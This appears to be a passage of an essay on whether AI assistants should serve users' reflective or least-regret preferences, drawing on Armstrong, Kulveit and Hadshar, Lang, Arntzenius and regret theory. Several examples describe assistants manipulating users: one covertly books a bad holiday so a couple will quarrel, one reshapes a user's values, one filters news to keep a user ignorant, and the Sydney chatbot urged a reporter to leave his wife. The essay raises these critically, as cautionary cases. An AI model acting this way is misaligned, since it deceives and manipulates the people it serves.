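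Stuart Armstrong's more cautious proposal, in *Learning (meta-)preferences*, starts from the preferences that a person's behaviour reveals and corrects them using the person's own meta-preferences. Some meta-preferences identify "unendorsed factors", influences on a decision that the person would rather not have, such as prejudice or worry. Others are requirements the person wants their decisions to meet, such as consistency over time. Under this proposal, an influence counts as a bias only if the person, at some level, regards it as one.

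If the bedtime user stays up late watching television for a month, the assistant would at first treat this as evidence that they prefer television to sleep. If the user also disowns the extra weight they give to immediate pleasure, the assistant removes that weight and concludes that they prefer sleep. It makes no such correction for a user who is happy to live for the moment, even if an economist would measure the same present bias (β) in both users.

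Armstrong lets higher-order preferences overrule lower ones, but he admits it is unclear how to weigh them. Someone may want to stop procrastinating, but not if it means losing their imagination, which thrives on idle hours. A third-order preference can then overrule part of the second-order one to protect the imagination. He suggests inferring these preferences from data that the AI can't influence, such as the person's behaviour over the past year, and keeping the extrapolation "quite conservative", close to the meta-preferences that people feel most strongly about. His proposal extrapolates the least of the three, and the person's existing views still determine what counts as an improvement.

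### Reflection can end in different places

Suppose a user is wondering whether to take a demanding job in another city. They plan to spend a week with a friend who loves her career and a week with an uncle who regrets his. If they visit the friend first, they may see the uncle as someone who chose the wrong career, but if they start with the uncle, they may see the friend as someone who hasn't yet noticed what she is missing. They would have the same conversations and learn the same facts in either order, yet the order can change which conviction they settle on.

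An assistant can't avoid this problem by choosing the route that leads to the right answer, because on this approach the right answer is whatever reflection produces. The post *Humans are not agents* gives an extreme example, in which the person with conflicting wishes about how long to live will permanently adopt the view of whichever of two philosophers they meet first. Whoever arranges the meetings determines what the person wants on reflection, and an assistant that manages a calendar can do this without intending to.

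One might instead ask the person how they want to reflect, but people can have conflicting preferences about that too. A user may trust long discussions with friends and also think that their friends talk them into things. Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar argue in *The self-unalignment problem* (2023) that including meta-preferences in a simple way just moves the conflict up a level. They suspect that a person has many, perhaps infinitely many, stable combinations of preferences and meta-preferences.

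The objection matters less for everyday assistance than for a complete theory of value. The user may reach different conclusions about whether to take the job, depending on how they think about it, and still conclude each time that they shouldn't accept it without reading the contract. Yudkowsky's restriction suggests that an assistant could imagine the user reflecting in several plausible ways, rely on the conclusions they all support, and leave the rest to the user. This works if the assistant considers ways of reflecting that really differ, which the user would find hard to check.

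For some choices, the user may have no reflective preference to predict. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) draws on Ruth Chang's account of "hard choices", where no option is better than the others but they are not exactly equal. Choosing between careers in philosophy, law and botany could be an example. According to Chang, people settle these choices by committing to one option, which then becomes the one they have most reason to take. An assistant that told a user what they would conclude on reflection would be claiming to know something the user has yet to decide.

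### The adviser may be a stranger

The fully informed adviser has to know what it is like to live each life the person could lead. Someone with that much knowledge might be so unlike the original person that the original would have no clear reason to listen. Rosati raised this objection in 1995. David Sobel had raised four related objections in 1994, and Muehlhauser and Williamson describe them.

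Sobel's first objection is that a person has too many possible idealized advisers. A person's outlook changes, so an idealized version of them at 20 may give different advice from an idealized version at 50. Picking one seems arbitrary, and combining them requires some way to weigh their views against each other.

The next two objections concern how the adviser acquires its knowledge. Suppose a person can judge some lives only by living them, and living one life can spoil their ability to judge another fairly. A quiet monastic life may look different to someone who remembers ten years as a rock musician. The adviser would then have to live each life, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel objects that memories of a life may be a poor guide to what it was like if the person remembering it has a very different outlook, and that the procedure might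 drive the adviser mad.

His last objection is that the adviser might compare the actual person's life with its own much richer one and conclude that the person would be better off dead. Someone with a severe brain injury might similarly misjudge their new life by comparing it with their old one.

Muehlhauser and Williamson reply that a philosophical theory that *defines* a person's good as whatever the adviser recommends has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, while an AI system that uses extrapolation to *estimate* a person's good needs only to learn something from the extrapolation. For the first three objections, they suggest a parliament of selves, in which the AI simulates versions of the person from different starting times and along different paths of development. These versions vote and trade with one another, so no single version has to live every life or forget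 anything.

A parliament still needs members and rules. Muehlhauser and Williamson note that if most possible lives would drive the person insane, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad". One commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* asks why a parliament should settle disputes within a person when philosophers don't accept it as a full solution to disputes between people.

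Another comment there, evidently by Yudkowsky, disputes the assumption that each possible self judges its own life correctly. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a wonderful idea, but he does not want that to count as a reason to give him any. He wants to judge the experiences of his possible future selves by his *current* values, without adopting the desires that those experiences would create. He also suspects that the last objection depends on people's habit of judging outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current position, and weighing losses roughly twice as heavily as gains. An adviser that judged the outcomes themselves, and knew how the actual person would experience them, wouldn't see an ordinary life as a terrible loss.

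This makes the adviser less of a stranger, but it also limits what it can teach. Someone who has never cared for music may find that two years of lessons make them love it. If only their current values count, that future love carries little weight unless they already want to become more musical. A developer has to choose between an adviser that could lead the user astray and one that can't see much beyond what the user already cares about, though either would do for a small decision such as whether to watch an episode at 23:40.

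### Whether a consistent person lies underneath

Much discussion of reflective preferences assumes that people have consistent preferences hidden by error and impulse. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized this assumption in 2016. They argue that much of behavioural welfare economics treats a person as an inner rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants. The economist then tries to recover the agent's preferences by "purifying" the person's choices of error. Infante and colleagues find no psychological reason to believe that the inner agent exists.

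Suppose a diner choosing between cake and fruit takes whichever is at the front of the counter. The diner may know exactly what is on offer and make no mistake in reasoning, but their appetite responds to what is in front of them. Perfect reasoning wouldn't necessarily remove this effect, so the diner may have no true preference between cake and fruit that is independent of how they are displayed.

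Armstrong gives an example of how demanding consistency can go wrong. In a well-known joke, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie rather than blueberry. When the waitress says there is also cherry, he says he'll have the blueberry in that case. Most people would want to avoid choosing like that. Yet a polite guest who takes the second-largest piece of cake breaks the same rule, because their choice depends on which other pieces are on the plate. An assistant that "corrected" the guest would hand them the largest piece. Armstrong's remedy is a further preference for putting politeness above the rule.

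A defender of reflective preferences can accept most of this criticism. The moved exam and the glass of bleach are mistakes whether or not the user has consistent preferences about everything else. Armstrong's scheme doesn't need an inner agent either, because it corrects only what the person disowns. But the defender can't infer from an inconsistent choice that there is a consistent preference the assistant should look for. If a user's choice of evening entertainment depends on what the screen shows first, an assistant may find no deeper preference to serve, and should pay attention to how it arranges the screen.

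### A person made of parts

Kulveit and Hadshar describe the problem using a toy model of a person with no inner rational agent. The person consists of several parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and an aggregation process, Σ, that turns the parts' goals into action. "What the person wants" could then mean whatever Σ produces, the goals of the individual parts, or what a better process would produce from the same parts.

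Suppose, for example, that one part of the bedtime user cares about fun and another about rest, and that each part scores three options. At 23:40, the user's Σ follows the strongest single wish. The table also shows three other rules that an assistant could apply to the same scores. The first adds the two scores for each option. The second multiplies them, as a standard model of bargaining does when failure to agree is worth zero to both sides. The third uses the lower of the two scores.

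| Option | Fun | Rest | Sum | Product | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the episode | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Watch half of it | 4 | 5 | 9 | 20 | 4 |
| Sleep | 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The strongest wish is for fun, at 9, so the user asks for the episode. Adding the scores also favours the whole episode, but multiplying them favours half an episode, as does choosing the option whose less satisfied part scores highest. An assistant can't settle this neutrally by making only changes that leave no part worse off, because every move between options harms either fun or rest.

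The scale also matters, because there is no obvious way to tell whether a point of fun equals a point of rest. Doubling every score for rest changes the sums to 11, 14 and 17, and the rule that favoured the episode now favours sleep. Muehlhauser and Williamson note the same difficulty in combining a person's views at different times. Multiplication avoids this problem, since doubling one column doubles every product and so their order stays the same, but that doesn't mean the user would accept half an episode as a fair settlement.

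Kulveit and Hadshar consider an AI aligned with each element of the model. If it aligns with the output of Σ, it plays the episode and may neglect the user's rest every night. A capable learner would also work out how the parts and Σ interact, and could change them to win more approval. In their example, a user asks for help being more productive at work. The assistant infers that the user would work more if they stopped caring about friends, family, sports and art, which take up their attention.

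If the AI aligns with the parts, it can replace Σ with a process it considers better. In Kulveit and Hadshar's example, a user asks for a nice holiday destination for themselves and their partner. The assistant simulates years of the user's inner dialogue and concludes that the user secretly wants to break up, stays only out of fear of living alone, and could overcome that fear by moving in with a friend. It then books a horrible place so that the couple will quarrel.

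The assistant makes two mistakes here, and they need different remedies. It treats a conclusion the user might reach as a decision the user has made, even though the fear and the attachment are also parts of this person. It then acts on that conclusion in secret. An assistant with the same suspicion could have booked a pleasant hotel, or asked whether the user was looking forward to the trip. Openness would prevent the worst of the harm, but it wouldn't settle whether the assistant should have simulated the relationship at all.

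The remaining approach is to train a large model to represent the whole person, with parts, world picture and Σ together, and presumably give every component more computing power. Kulveit and Hadshar object that nobody knows whether the components would grow in proportion. Some values are harder to work out than others. If what rest requires is easier to calculate than what a good friendship requires, extra computation could strengthen the value of rest at the expense of friendship. The outcome might then depend more on how the model computes than on what the person originally wanted.

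Kulveit and Hadshar also discuss a theorem by Andrew Critch about a machine that serves several parties with different beliefs. Suppose the machine's policy can't be changed to make one party better off without making another worse off, with each party judging by its own beliefs. The theorem shows that such a policy must over time favour whichever party predicts events best. In effect, the policy multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what happened. If two parts of a person start with equal weights, and one repeatedly gives a probability of 0.8 to what happens while the other gives 0.4, the first has twice the weight of the second after one event and 32 times after five. A part that is bad at forecasting would lose its influence, however much its concerns matter to the person. Kulveit and Hadshar find this "somewhat cruel".

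They think Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition at least addresses the right problem but is far from anything an engineer could use as a training objective. They conclude that a developer who has no explicit account of how an AI handles inner conflict can't predict what the AI will end up serving. They illustrate this with a 2023 conversation in which Microsoft's chatbot Sydney declared its love for a reporter and urged him to leave his wife. The reporter presumably wanted to stay married, but he also wanted a great story, and the conversation gave him one.

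### When considered principles are worse than impulses

Reflection can also make a person's choices worse. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. He resolves to turn Jim in, but when slave hunters question him, he lies to protect Jim and afterwards blames himself for weakness. Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves moral credit because he responds to the fact that Jim is a person like himself, although he never concludes that his principles are mistaken.

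An assistant that served Huck's calmly stated preference would help him hand Jim over. Serving his second-order desires would have the same result, because Huck wishes he had the strength to do what he thinks is right. Only the third version of reflection might lead the assistant to protect Jim, since a fully informed and clear-headed Huck might abandon the beliefs he grew up with.

How reassuring this is depends on what "clear-headed" means. Huck has spent weeks on a raft with Jim and isn't missing any obvious fact about him, but he doesn't let those facts count against his principles. A developer who builds an idealized Huck who does let them count has added some of their own moral judgement. That judgement is right in this case, but the resulting assistant no longer relies only on what the user would think. A real assistant is also much more likely to have the calm statement than the idealized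 version.

A student with a strict revision plan may feel a sudden urge to visit a friend who sounded low on the phone. The plan is the student's reflective preference, but the urge responds to something the plan left out. An assistant that serves reflective preferences well would therefore treat some impulses as evidence of what the user cares about and ask what prompted them, rather than only holding the user to the plan.

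### Telling a change of mind from a lapse

Even a good record of someone's reflective preferences goes out of date. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem for personalized AI advisers, which help people live by their own values. An adviser can "drop anchor" and preserve the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever values the user now professes. The first policy can bind people to convictions they have outgrown, while an adviser following the second accepts every excuse.

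Lang's adviser keeps two models, one of the user as they are and one of the person they aspire to be. Its advice always aims to move the user from the first towards the second, so it doesn't have to choose between them. The Anchoring Problem arises when the user rejects the models. For example, a host offers the user a meat dish, and the adviser reminds the user that they aspire to be a vegetarian. The user replies that this isn't who they are.

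Lang lists three possible explanations: the models were wrong all along, the user's values have changed, or the models are right and the user denies it through self-ignorance or akrasia (acting against one's own better judgement). If the user is honest and knows themselves well, "I never believed that" suggests the first explanation and "I no longer believe that" suggests the second, but someone making excuses can say either.

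A genuine change of mind can sound just like an excuse. Lang discusses a user who accepts utilitarianism, the moral theory that one should do whatever produces the most wellbeing overall. When the adviser suggests giving away a large part of their income, the user replies that the theory is too demanding. The advice may have exposed a real flaw in the theory, or the user may still believe it but prefer to keep the money.

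Lang approaches such cases using the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between two kinds of inner conflict. Someone with one day in a town may have to choose between a hike and a concert, but can value both without contradiction. But when an aspiring vegetarian enjoys meat, the outlook she endorses says that this pleasure shouldn't count at all, while her other outlook treats it as a good reason to eat meat. According to Callard, deliberation can't settle this second kind of conflict, and akrasia occurs only in this kind. Lang concludes that the adviser should support the endorsed outlook by default but remain open to challenge, because the other outlook may be the beginning of a new aspiration, as it arguably is with Huck.

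To find out whether a user's values have changed, Lang proposes "co-reasoning", an exchange in which both sides have to give reasons. The adviser points to patterns in the user's past behaviour, and the user contributes experience and self-knowledge that the adviser lacks. The user has to justify only the claim that their values have changed, not the new value itself. The more abrupt, significant and poorly explained the change, the more explanation the adviser may ask for. If the evidence remains unclear, the adviser leaves its models of the user unchanged for now.

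At 23:40, the user might say they no longer care about early nights. The timing is suspicious, so the adviser asks what has changed. "I start work at noon from tomorrow" would be a good enough reason. If the user gives no reason, the adviser can only decline to record a new aspiration. Co-reasoning doesn't permit it to lock the screen, since Lang rejects both vetoes and coercion. The user could then watch the episode, and the adviser would still remember the noon message the next day.

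Lang also suggests treating the feeling that one has betrayed oneself as evidence of a lapse, and feeling estranged from the old ideal as evidence of a real change. Lang accepts that these feelings are not conclusive, and Huck's guilt would mislead an adviser that relied on them.

Co-reasoning is a philosophical proposal, and Lang reports no trial of it with users. Its advantage over the other approaches is that the user takes part in the reflection and can object to a mistaken conclusion. But people often trust machines too readily, and Lang acknowledges that a user may accept a false claim about their own values and then make it true by acting on it. Lang proposes letting users choose how much the assistant influences them, with a cautious default of factual answers in neutral wording. Co-reasoning also takes time and some skill at introspection, and Lang leaves open how to design it for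 people who have little self-insight or can't sustain a long discussion.

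## Serving what the person would least regret

People who struggle to say in advance what they would want on reflection often find it easy to say afterwards that a choice was a mistake. An assistant that serves least-regret preferences tries to act on that later judgment. The user hasn't made that judgment yet when they ask for help, so the assistant has to predict it.

### Feeling regret and judging a choice

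People use "regret" for both a painful feeling and a judgement that another choice would have been better. Either can occur without the other. Someone who leaves a party at ten and later hears that an old friend arrived at eleven may feel a pang but still think leaving was sensible. A smoker may think every evening that they shouldn't have smoked that day, yet feel very little about it.

Philosophers who ask whether it is rational to avoid regret often mean the judgement rather than the feeling. Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan, whose argument Bnefsi discusses in *Future Bias and Regret*, define regret as preferring that one had done otherwise. The judgement is also a better target for an assistant, because an assistant could reduce the feeling by distracting the user, consoling them, or changing what they care about, without improving their choice.

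Regret may also be hard to forecast. Bjälkebring, Västfjäll and colleagues (2016), in *Regulation of Experienced and Anticipated Regret in Daily Decision Making*, had 108 people keep an online diary for eight days. Participants regretted 30 per cent of the decisions they had made but expected to regret 70 per cent of the ones they were about to make. These were different decisions, so the gap doesn't prove any particular forecast wrong. Still, an assistant that relied on users' forecasts would probably steer them away from many choices they wouldn't have regretted.

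### Counting regret in one decision

Economists, statisticians and computer scientists use "regret" in several technical senses, which can lead to opposite advice about the same choice. Suppose a user asks whether to put some savings into a friend's business. If they invest, they gain 40 with probability 0.75 and lose 80 with probability 0.25. If they don't, they get 0. These numbers measure how much each result matters to the user, so they already reflect that losing money can hurt more than gaining it helps. The expected value of investing is 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 80 = 10, which is better than the 0 from not investing.

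Regret here is the difference between what the user gets and the best they could have got, given how things turned out. A user who does not invest has a regret of 40 if the business would have succeeded, and a user who invests has a regret of 80 if it fails. In the other two cases, regret is zero.

| Way of scoring | Venture | Staying put | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.25 × 80 = 20 | 0.75 × 40 = 30 | Venture |
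| Expected squared regret | 0.25 × 80² = 1,600 | 0.75 × 40² = 1,200 | Staying put |
| Worst-case regret | 80 | 40 | Staying put |

The first row agrees with expected value, and it always will. In every possible outcome, regret is the best available payoff minus the payoff of the chosen option. Averaging over the outcomes gives

expected regret of an option = expected best payoff − expected value of the option

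The first term on the right is the same whatever the user chooses. The best payoff is 40 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, which averages 30. The venture therefore has an expected regret of 30 − 10 = 20, and staying put has an expected regret of 30 − 0 = 30. The option with the highest expected value always has the lowest expected regret, provided that the choice doesn't affect the probabilities. An assistant that minimizes regret in this linear sense therefore gives the same advice as one that maximizes expected value.

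The advice changes if large regrets count for more than in proportion to their size. Squaring each regret, for example, makes a regret of 80 four times as bad as a regret of 40. In 1982, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published regret theory, which uses a more general version, and David Bell published similar work. If a choice yields x and the alternative would have yielded y, the person's satisfaction is x + R(x − y), where R captures regret when the difference is negative and rejoicing when it is positive. In this theory, people anticipate these reactions and take them into account when they choose. If R is a straight line, the options again rank by expected value.

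Whether an assistant should give large regrets extra weight depends on what the weight represents. Someone who would lie awake for months after losing 80 has a good reason not to invest. But the assistant can count that misery as a consequence of investing, alongside the money, without making it a goal to minimize regret.

The last row of the table follows Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule, which picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The rule doesn't use probabilities, which is convenient when nobody can estimate them but makes it look too cautious when somebody can. Under this rule, staying put would still be the best option if the chance of failure fell to one in a million.

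Both rules that favour staying put can also give a different result when an irrelevant option is added. Suppose the assistant mentions a reckless investment that would gain 120 if the business succeeds and lose 400 if it fails. Its expected value is −10, so the user should ignore it. But once it is an option, staying put could leave the user 120 short of the best payoff, while the original venture would leave them 80 short whether the business succeeds or fails. Savage's rule minimises worst-case regret, so it now favours the venture. Expected squared regret is also lower for the venture, at 6,400 against 10,800 for staying put. An assistant that followed either rule could therefore change its recommendation by choosing which bad options to mention.

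In machine learning, an algorithm's "cumulative regret" is the total by which it does worse over a series of choices than if it had always taken the best single option. Suppose an assistant books restaurants for a hundred evenings. It books the user's favourite, worth 8 an evening, for eighty of them and tries places worth 5 on the other twenty. Its cumulative regret is 20 × 3 = 60, even if the user enjoyed the variety and doesn't regret any of those evenings.

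### What the user never finds out

A user who invests and loses 80 knows that staying put would have been better, but a user who stays put may never learn what they missed, perhaps because the friend can't start the business without them. They might then feel almost no regret. The venture would have an expected felt regret of 20 and staying put almost none, so an assistant that minimized felt regret would recommend staying put. If users always learned how both options would have gone, the same calculation would favour the venture.

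Such an assistant can also reduce regret by keeping the user ignorant. It can filter out the news if the friend finds another investor and prospers, and pass the news on if the business collapses, since the user will be relieved. This wouldn't work on everyone, because some people imagine the best about whatever they turned down. But it shows why the later judge should be someone who knows, as far as anyone can find out, how the alternatives went. That person is partly hypothetical, so identifying what the user would least regret involves some of the same difficulty as working out what a better-informed user would think.

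### Why foreseeable regret looks like a mistake

The simplest argument for trusting your later self is that they know more. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) gives the example of a friend who shares all your beliefs and values, and then learns something he isn't allowed to tell you. He may still advise you, and you should surely take his advice. Your later self is in much the same position.

Arntzenius proposes that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. He calls this Piaf's maxim, after the singer Edith Piaf. He states it more exactly as Desire Reflection, the principle that how desirable an option seems to you now should equal the average of how desirable you expect it to seem later.

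The investor can satisfy this principle despite a one-in-four chance of strongly regretting the venture. They value it at 10 now. Later they will value it at 40 with probability 0.75 and at −80 with probability 0.25, which also averages 10. The principle only rules out expecting to value the venture less later, on average, because that expectation would already be a reason to value it less today.

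That makes the maxim easier to accept, but it also weakens the case for treating least regret as a separate target. If the later self differs only in having learned more, the user should expect that self's verdict to match their own careful estimate now. Considering the later self helps when the assistant can predict something the user can't. For example, a user may be sure they will finish a language course, while the assistant has seen thousands of people buy one and abandon it in the second week.

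The argument also assumes that the later self judges at least as well as the earlier one. At noon, the bedtime user knows that they will want to watch the episode at 23:40, but nobody would advise them to adopt that preference at noon just because it comes later. *No Regrets* allows you to prefer bananas today while knowing that you will prefer oranges tomorrow. But Desire Reflection forbids wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning you will want an orange for that same lunch. The bedtime user has the same kind of conflict between present and future desires, and Desire Reflection doesn't determine whether they should change their mind at noon or at 23:40.

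For his own argument, Arntzenius needs only a weaker principle covering preference changes that come purely from new evidence. *Desire Reflection*, a blog post replying to him, similarly treats the principle as plausible only under "no-knocks-on-the-head" constraints, which rule out cases where something has damaged the later self's judgement.

Sullivan defends a more modest principle in her book *Time Biases* (reviewed in Campbell 2019). Given certain relevant information, it permits but doesn't require people to prefer an option they know they will never regret to one they know they will eventually regret. The principle applies only when people know what they will regret, so it doesn't cover the investor.

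Even this permission has strange results for people who stop caring about pleasures once they are over. Campbell describes Sullivan's example of a choice between 10 units of pleasure now and 1 unit later. If such a person takes the 10, they will soon count them as nothing and wish they still had the 1 to look forward to. But if they wait for the 1, they will never wish they had taken the 10, because by then those would be in the past too. So to avoid regret, they would choose the 1 unit, even though it is a tenth of the pleasure.

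Sullivan concludes that it is irrational to disregard past pleasures completely. Some users may do so anyway, which is a problem for developers because an assistant that served those users' later judgement would leave them with less pleasure. Bnefsi thinks that accepting less pleasure later wouldn't even prevent regret. In a version with cookies, a boy can have two now or one at a later time of his choosing. Once he has eaten the single cookie, he will wish he had scheduled it for later still. Since he will have some regret either way, he should choose the less regrettable option and take the two cookies.

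Avoiding regret can also leave a person with less money. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or together with a visible box that holds $1. The closed box holds $10 if a predictor, who is right 90 per cent of the time, expected you to leave the dollar behind, and nothing otherwise. People who take just the closed box average $9, and people who take both average $2. Pruss (2025) nevertheless argues for taking both in *An immediate regret principle*, because anyone who decides to take one box immediately regrets leaving the visible dollar, while anyone who takes both has no regrets. Arntzenius also favours taking both and isn't troubled by the lower winnings, because a predictor could just as easily reward people for being foolish. A critic can still ask why an assistant should help someone avoid a slight regret if that leaves them with less money.

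Sometimes no choice avoids regret. Arntzenius discusses a case of Andy Egan's in which Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that he is one, so pressing has an expected value of 8.9. But deciding to press would be strong evidence that he is a psychopath, raising the chance to 90 per cent and making pressing look worse than not pressing. If he decides not to press, he becomes sure that he isn't one, and pressing then looks worth 10.

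Arntzenius suggests that Johnny should end his deliberation undecided, at the point where neither option looks better, though he admits he is not entirely happy with this solution. Users rarely face buttons like Johnny's, but many have a milder form of the problem. Whichever flat they turn down starts to look like the better one as soon as they sign the lease, so an assistant can't spare them regret by choosing well.

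### When a good decision turns out badly

People tend to judge a decision by its result, even when the result depended on luck. Psychologists call this outcome bias. An investor who loses money may conclude that the advice was bad, and someone who wins the lottery may conclude that buying the ticket was clever. A user who goes to bed on the assistant's advice may say the advice was wrong if unforecast snow then closes their office.

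Luck would cancel out over many users if they praised and blamed the assistant in exact proportion to their results, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't show how much someone gained or lost. If the business lost 200 when it failed instead of 80, the expected value of investing would be −20, yet three quarters of the investors would still be pleased.

One remedy is to define regret so that luck drops out. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, do this while studying how software can learn a goal from people's comparisons of two short stretches of behaviour. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the stretch that collects more reward. Knox and colleagues propose that people prefer the one that departs less from the best possible decisions. They define its regret as

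regret = Σₜ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here V*(sₜ) is the best expected result from the situation at step t, and Q*(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected result of taking action aₜ there and then acting as well as possible. In the investor's case, V* is 10, Q* is 10 for investing, and Q* is 0 for staying put. Investing therefore has a regret of 0 and staying put has a regret of 10, whether or not the business would succeed.

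The definition also captures progress towards a goal that hasn't been reached yet. Suppose every step has a reward of −1, and compare two steps towards the goal with two steps away from it. Both pairs have a total reward of −2. But going the wrong way wastes two steps and takes two more to undo, so its regret is 4, the figure that *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives for a similar example. Someone comparing the two pairs would presumably prefer the steps towards the goal.

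When Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences between stretches of a simple delivery game, their regret model predicted the answers better than the usual model, and software that learned from it generally performed better. This is good evidence that people consider more than the reward collected so far. It doesn't show that they forgive bad luck, because nothing in the game happened by chance. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or the design of the questions can influence which one they judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores the idea of steering people towards a chosen model.

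Regret in this sense may already play a part in how developers train chatbots. Knox argues in *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks* that the score RLHF learns for a reply is better understood as this kind of regret with the sign reversed than as a reward. On that reading, a person who compares two replies before acting on either supplies regret preferences in the technical sense, even though they have said nothing about what they will regret.

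Removing luck also removes much of what hindsight was supposed to add. If every later discovery counts as luck, the later self can only repeat what a careful person would have said at the time. A developer therefore has to separate surprises nobody could have predicted, such as the snow, from facts someone could have checked. If the friend turns out to have already bankrupted two businesses, the investor has a fair complaint against an assistant that never checked.

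### Being glad afterwards

Elizabeth Harman argued in 2009 that "I'll be glad I did it, so I should do it" can be poor reasoning even when the prediction is true. The same problem arises when an assistant correctly predicts that a user will be glad they followed its advice. In one of Harman's cases, a teenager is deciding whether to have a child now or wait until she can give a child a better start. If she has the child now, she will love that particular child and reasonably be glad she didn't wait. But this doesn't show that she was right not to wait, since she would have loved a later child just as much.

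R. Jay Wallace reaches a similar conclusion in his work on affirmation. When people wholeheartedly affirm someone they love, they are also committed to affirming the events that made that person's existence possible, which may include bad decisions. The young mother may still think her decision was unjustified but be unable to wish she had waited, in which case she has no regret by Greene and Sullivan's definition.

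Less dramatic decisions work the same way. A user moves to Leeds on an assistant's advice and meets their future husband there. Ten years later they wouldn't undo the move, even if the job was dreadful and the assistant had overlooked obvious warnings. Had they moved to Bristol, they might now be equally grateful for that. When a person would end up glad of whichever option they chose, predictions of regret can't show which is better. The problem is greatest with people, vocations and places that the user comes to love. It is much smaller with things like phone contracts, since hardly anyone becomes too attached to one to see that it was overpriced.

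When people ask what they will regret, they may be asking how a choice fits their understanding of themselves rather than asking for a forecast. Schroeder (2019), in *Why You'll Regret Not Reading This Paper*, examines how people use anticipated regret in major life decisions. He argues that the role of narrative in people's self-understanding explains why anticipated regret matters in these cases, and that the most obvious explanations do not. *When should we regret?* similarly describes regret as reflecting who people take themselves to be. If Schroeder is right, someone who asks whether they would regret leaving medicine may be asking whether leaving would fit the story of their life, and a reply that 80 per cent of similar doctors were satisfied would not answer that question.

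### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they can't learn in any other way. She calls these experiences transformative, and becoming a parent is the best-known example. According to Paul, a person can't know what being a parent will be like for them until they are one. The experience may also change what they care about, so that someone who used to love parties comes to prefer evenings at home. Before choosing, they don't know how good the outcome will be for them, or whether to judge it by the preferences they have now or the ones they may have afterward.

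An assistant can draw on the experience of many people who have already made such choices. But Villiger (2026) argues in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that it still can't make the choices rational, even if we generously assume that it draws correct conclusions from any relevant data.

His first reason is that even if other parents could report that parenthood was worth 20 to them, a prospective parent couldn't use the number without matching two points on those parents' scale with two points on their own. The same is true of a temperature on an unfamiliar scale. Ratings such as "liked" and "extremely liked" are easier to collect, but people may understand the words differently, and liking is only part of what makes an outcome valuable.

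Bioethicists have proposed a personalized patient preference predictor for patients who can't speak for themselves. It would combine data about similar people with the patient's own emails and posts to estimate what treatment they would choose. Villiger considers using such a system for transformative choices, such as whether to become a parent, and finds a dilemma. The system might use data on how often someone watches videos of babies, but only data from other people can show what this implies about parenthood. If the system relies only on patterns in this person's own life, those patterns can't concern parenthood, because the person has never experienced it.

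This objection seems weaker than Villiger suggests. People sensibly take medicines because of how they affected other patients, without knowing how their own bodies will respond. If the system reliably predicted who would later regret their choice, a prospective parent would have good reason to listen, even though the prediction drew on other people's values. Sullivan similarly rejects Paul's argument and, as Campbell reports, recommends imagining an impartial spectator who chooses on the person's behalf. The spectator needs to know whether the outcome will be worthwhile for that person, but doesn't have to imagine how it will feel to them.

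But reports from parents have the weakness that Harman identified. People who love their children will seldom wish them away, so we would expect little regret even if many had been wrong to have children when they did. The assistant can accurately predict that the user will be glad to have had a child and still not know whether to encourage them to have one.

Villiger also considers a digital twin, a language model trained on a person's own data and then altered to represent them as a parent. Talking to it might make their future self seem less foreign. He doubts this would work better than talking to an actual parent who used to be similar to the person, since the twin only imitates someone who has had a child.

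His last argument holds even if every prediction is accurate. Suppose the assistant knows that the user would value parenthood at −5 by their present standards and +5 by the standards they would acquire. More data cannot settle how much weight each set of standards should get, because that is a question about what ought to matter. A least-regret target favours the future self's standards by default. A developer who adopts it for such choices therefore takes a side, perhaps unknowingly, in an open philosophical dispute.

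### When to ask

A user's verdict on a choice can change long after the consequences are known. *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret* (Gilovich and Medvec, 1994) used telephone surveys, questionnaires and interviews, and found that people's biggest regrets tended to be about things they had failed to do. Earlier research had found that people regret a bad result more when it came from action than from inaction. Gilovich and Medvec reconcile the two findings by arguing that actions cause more pain in the short term, while people regret inactions more in the long run.

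This pattern could reverse the advice about the friend's business. An assistant that minimized regret over the next month would give more weight to the user losing 80, while one that looked thirty years ahead would give more weight to the user never having tried. But the long-run pattern doesn't show that people would have been better off acting, because someone who never started a business never sees it fail and can imagine that it would have thrived.

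Regret about self-control shifts in a similar way. *Repenting Hyperopia* reports that regret over choosing virtue over vice, such as work over pleasure, grows as the choice recedes. The paper attributes this to a broader view of life, which frees people from guilt about indulgence and lets them see how much enjoyment they have missed. At breakfast, the bedtime user may be annoyed that they watched the episode, but at sixty they may wish they had spent more evenings that way. At sixty, though, they would be judging how they had lived overall. They could wish they had been less strict in general and still think they should have gone to sleep on this particular Tuesday, with an early start the next day.

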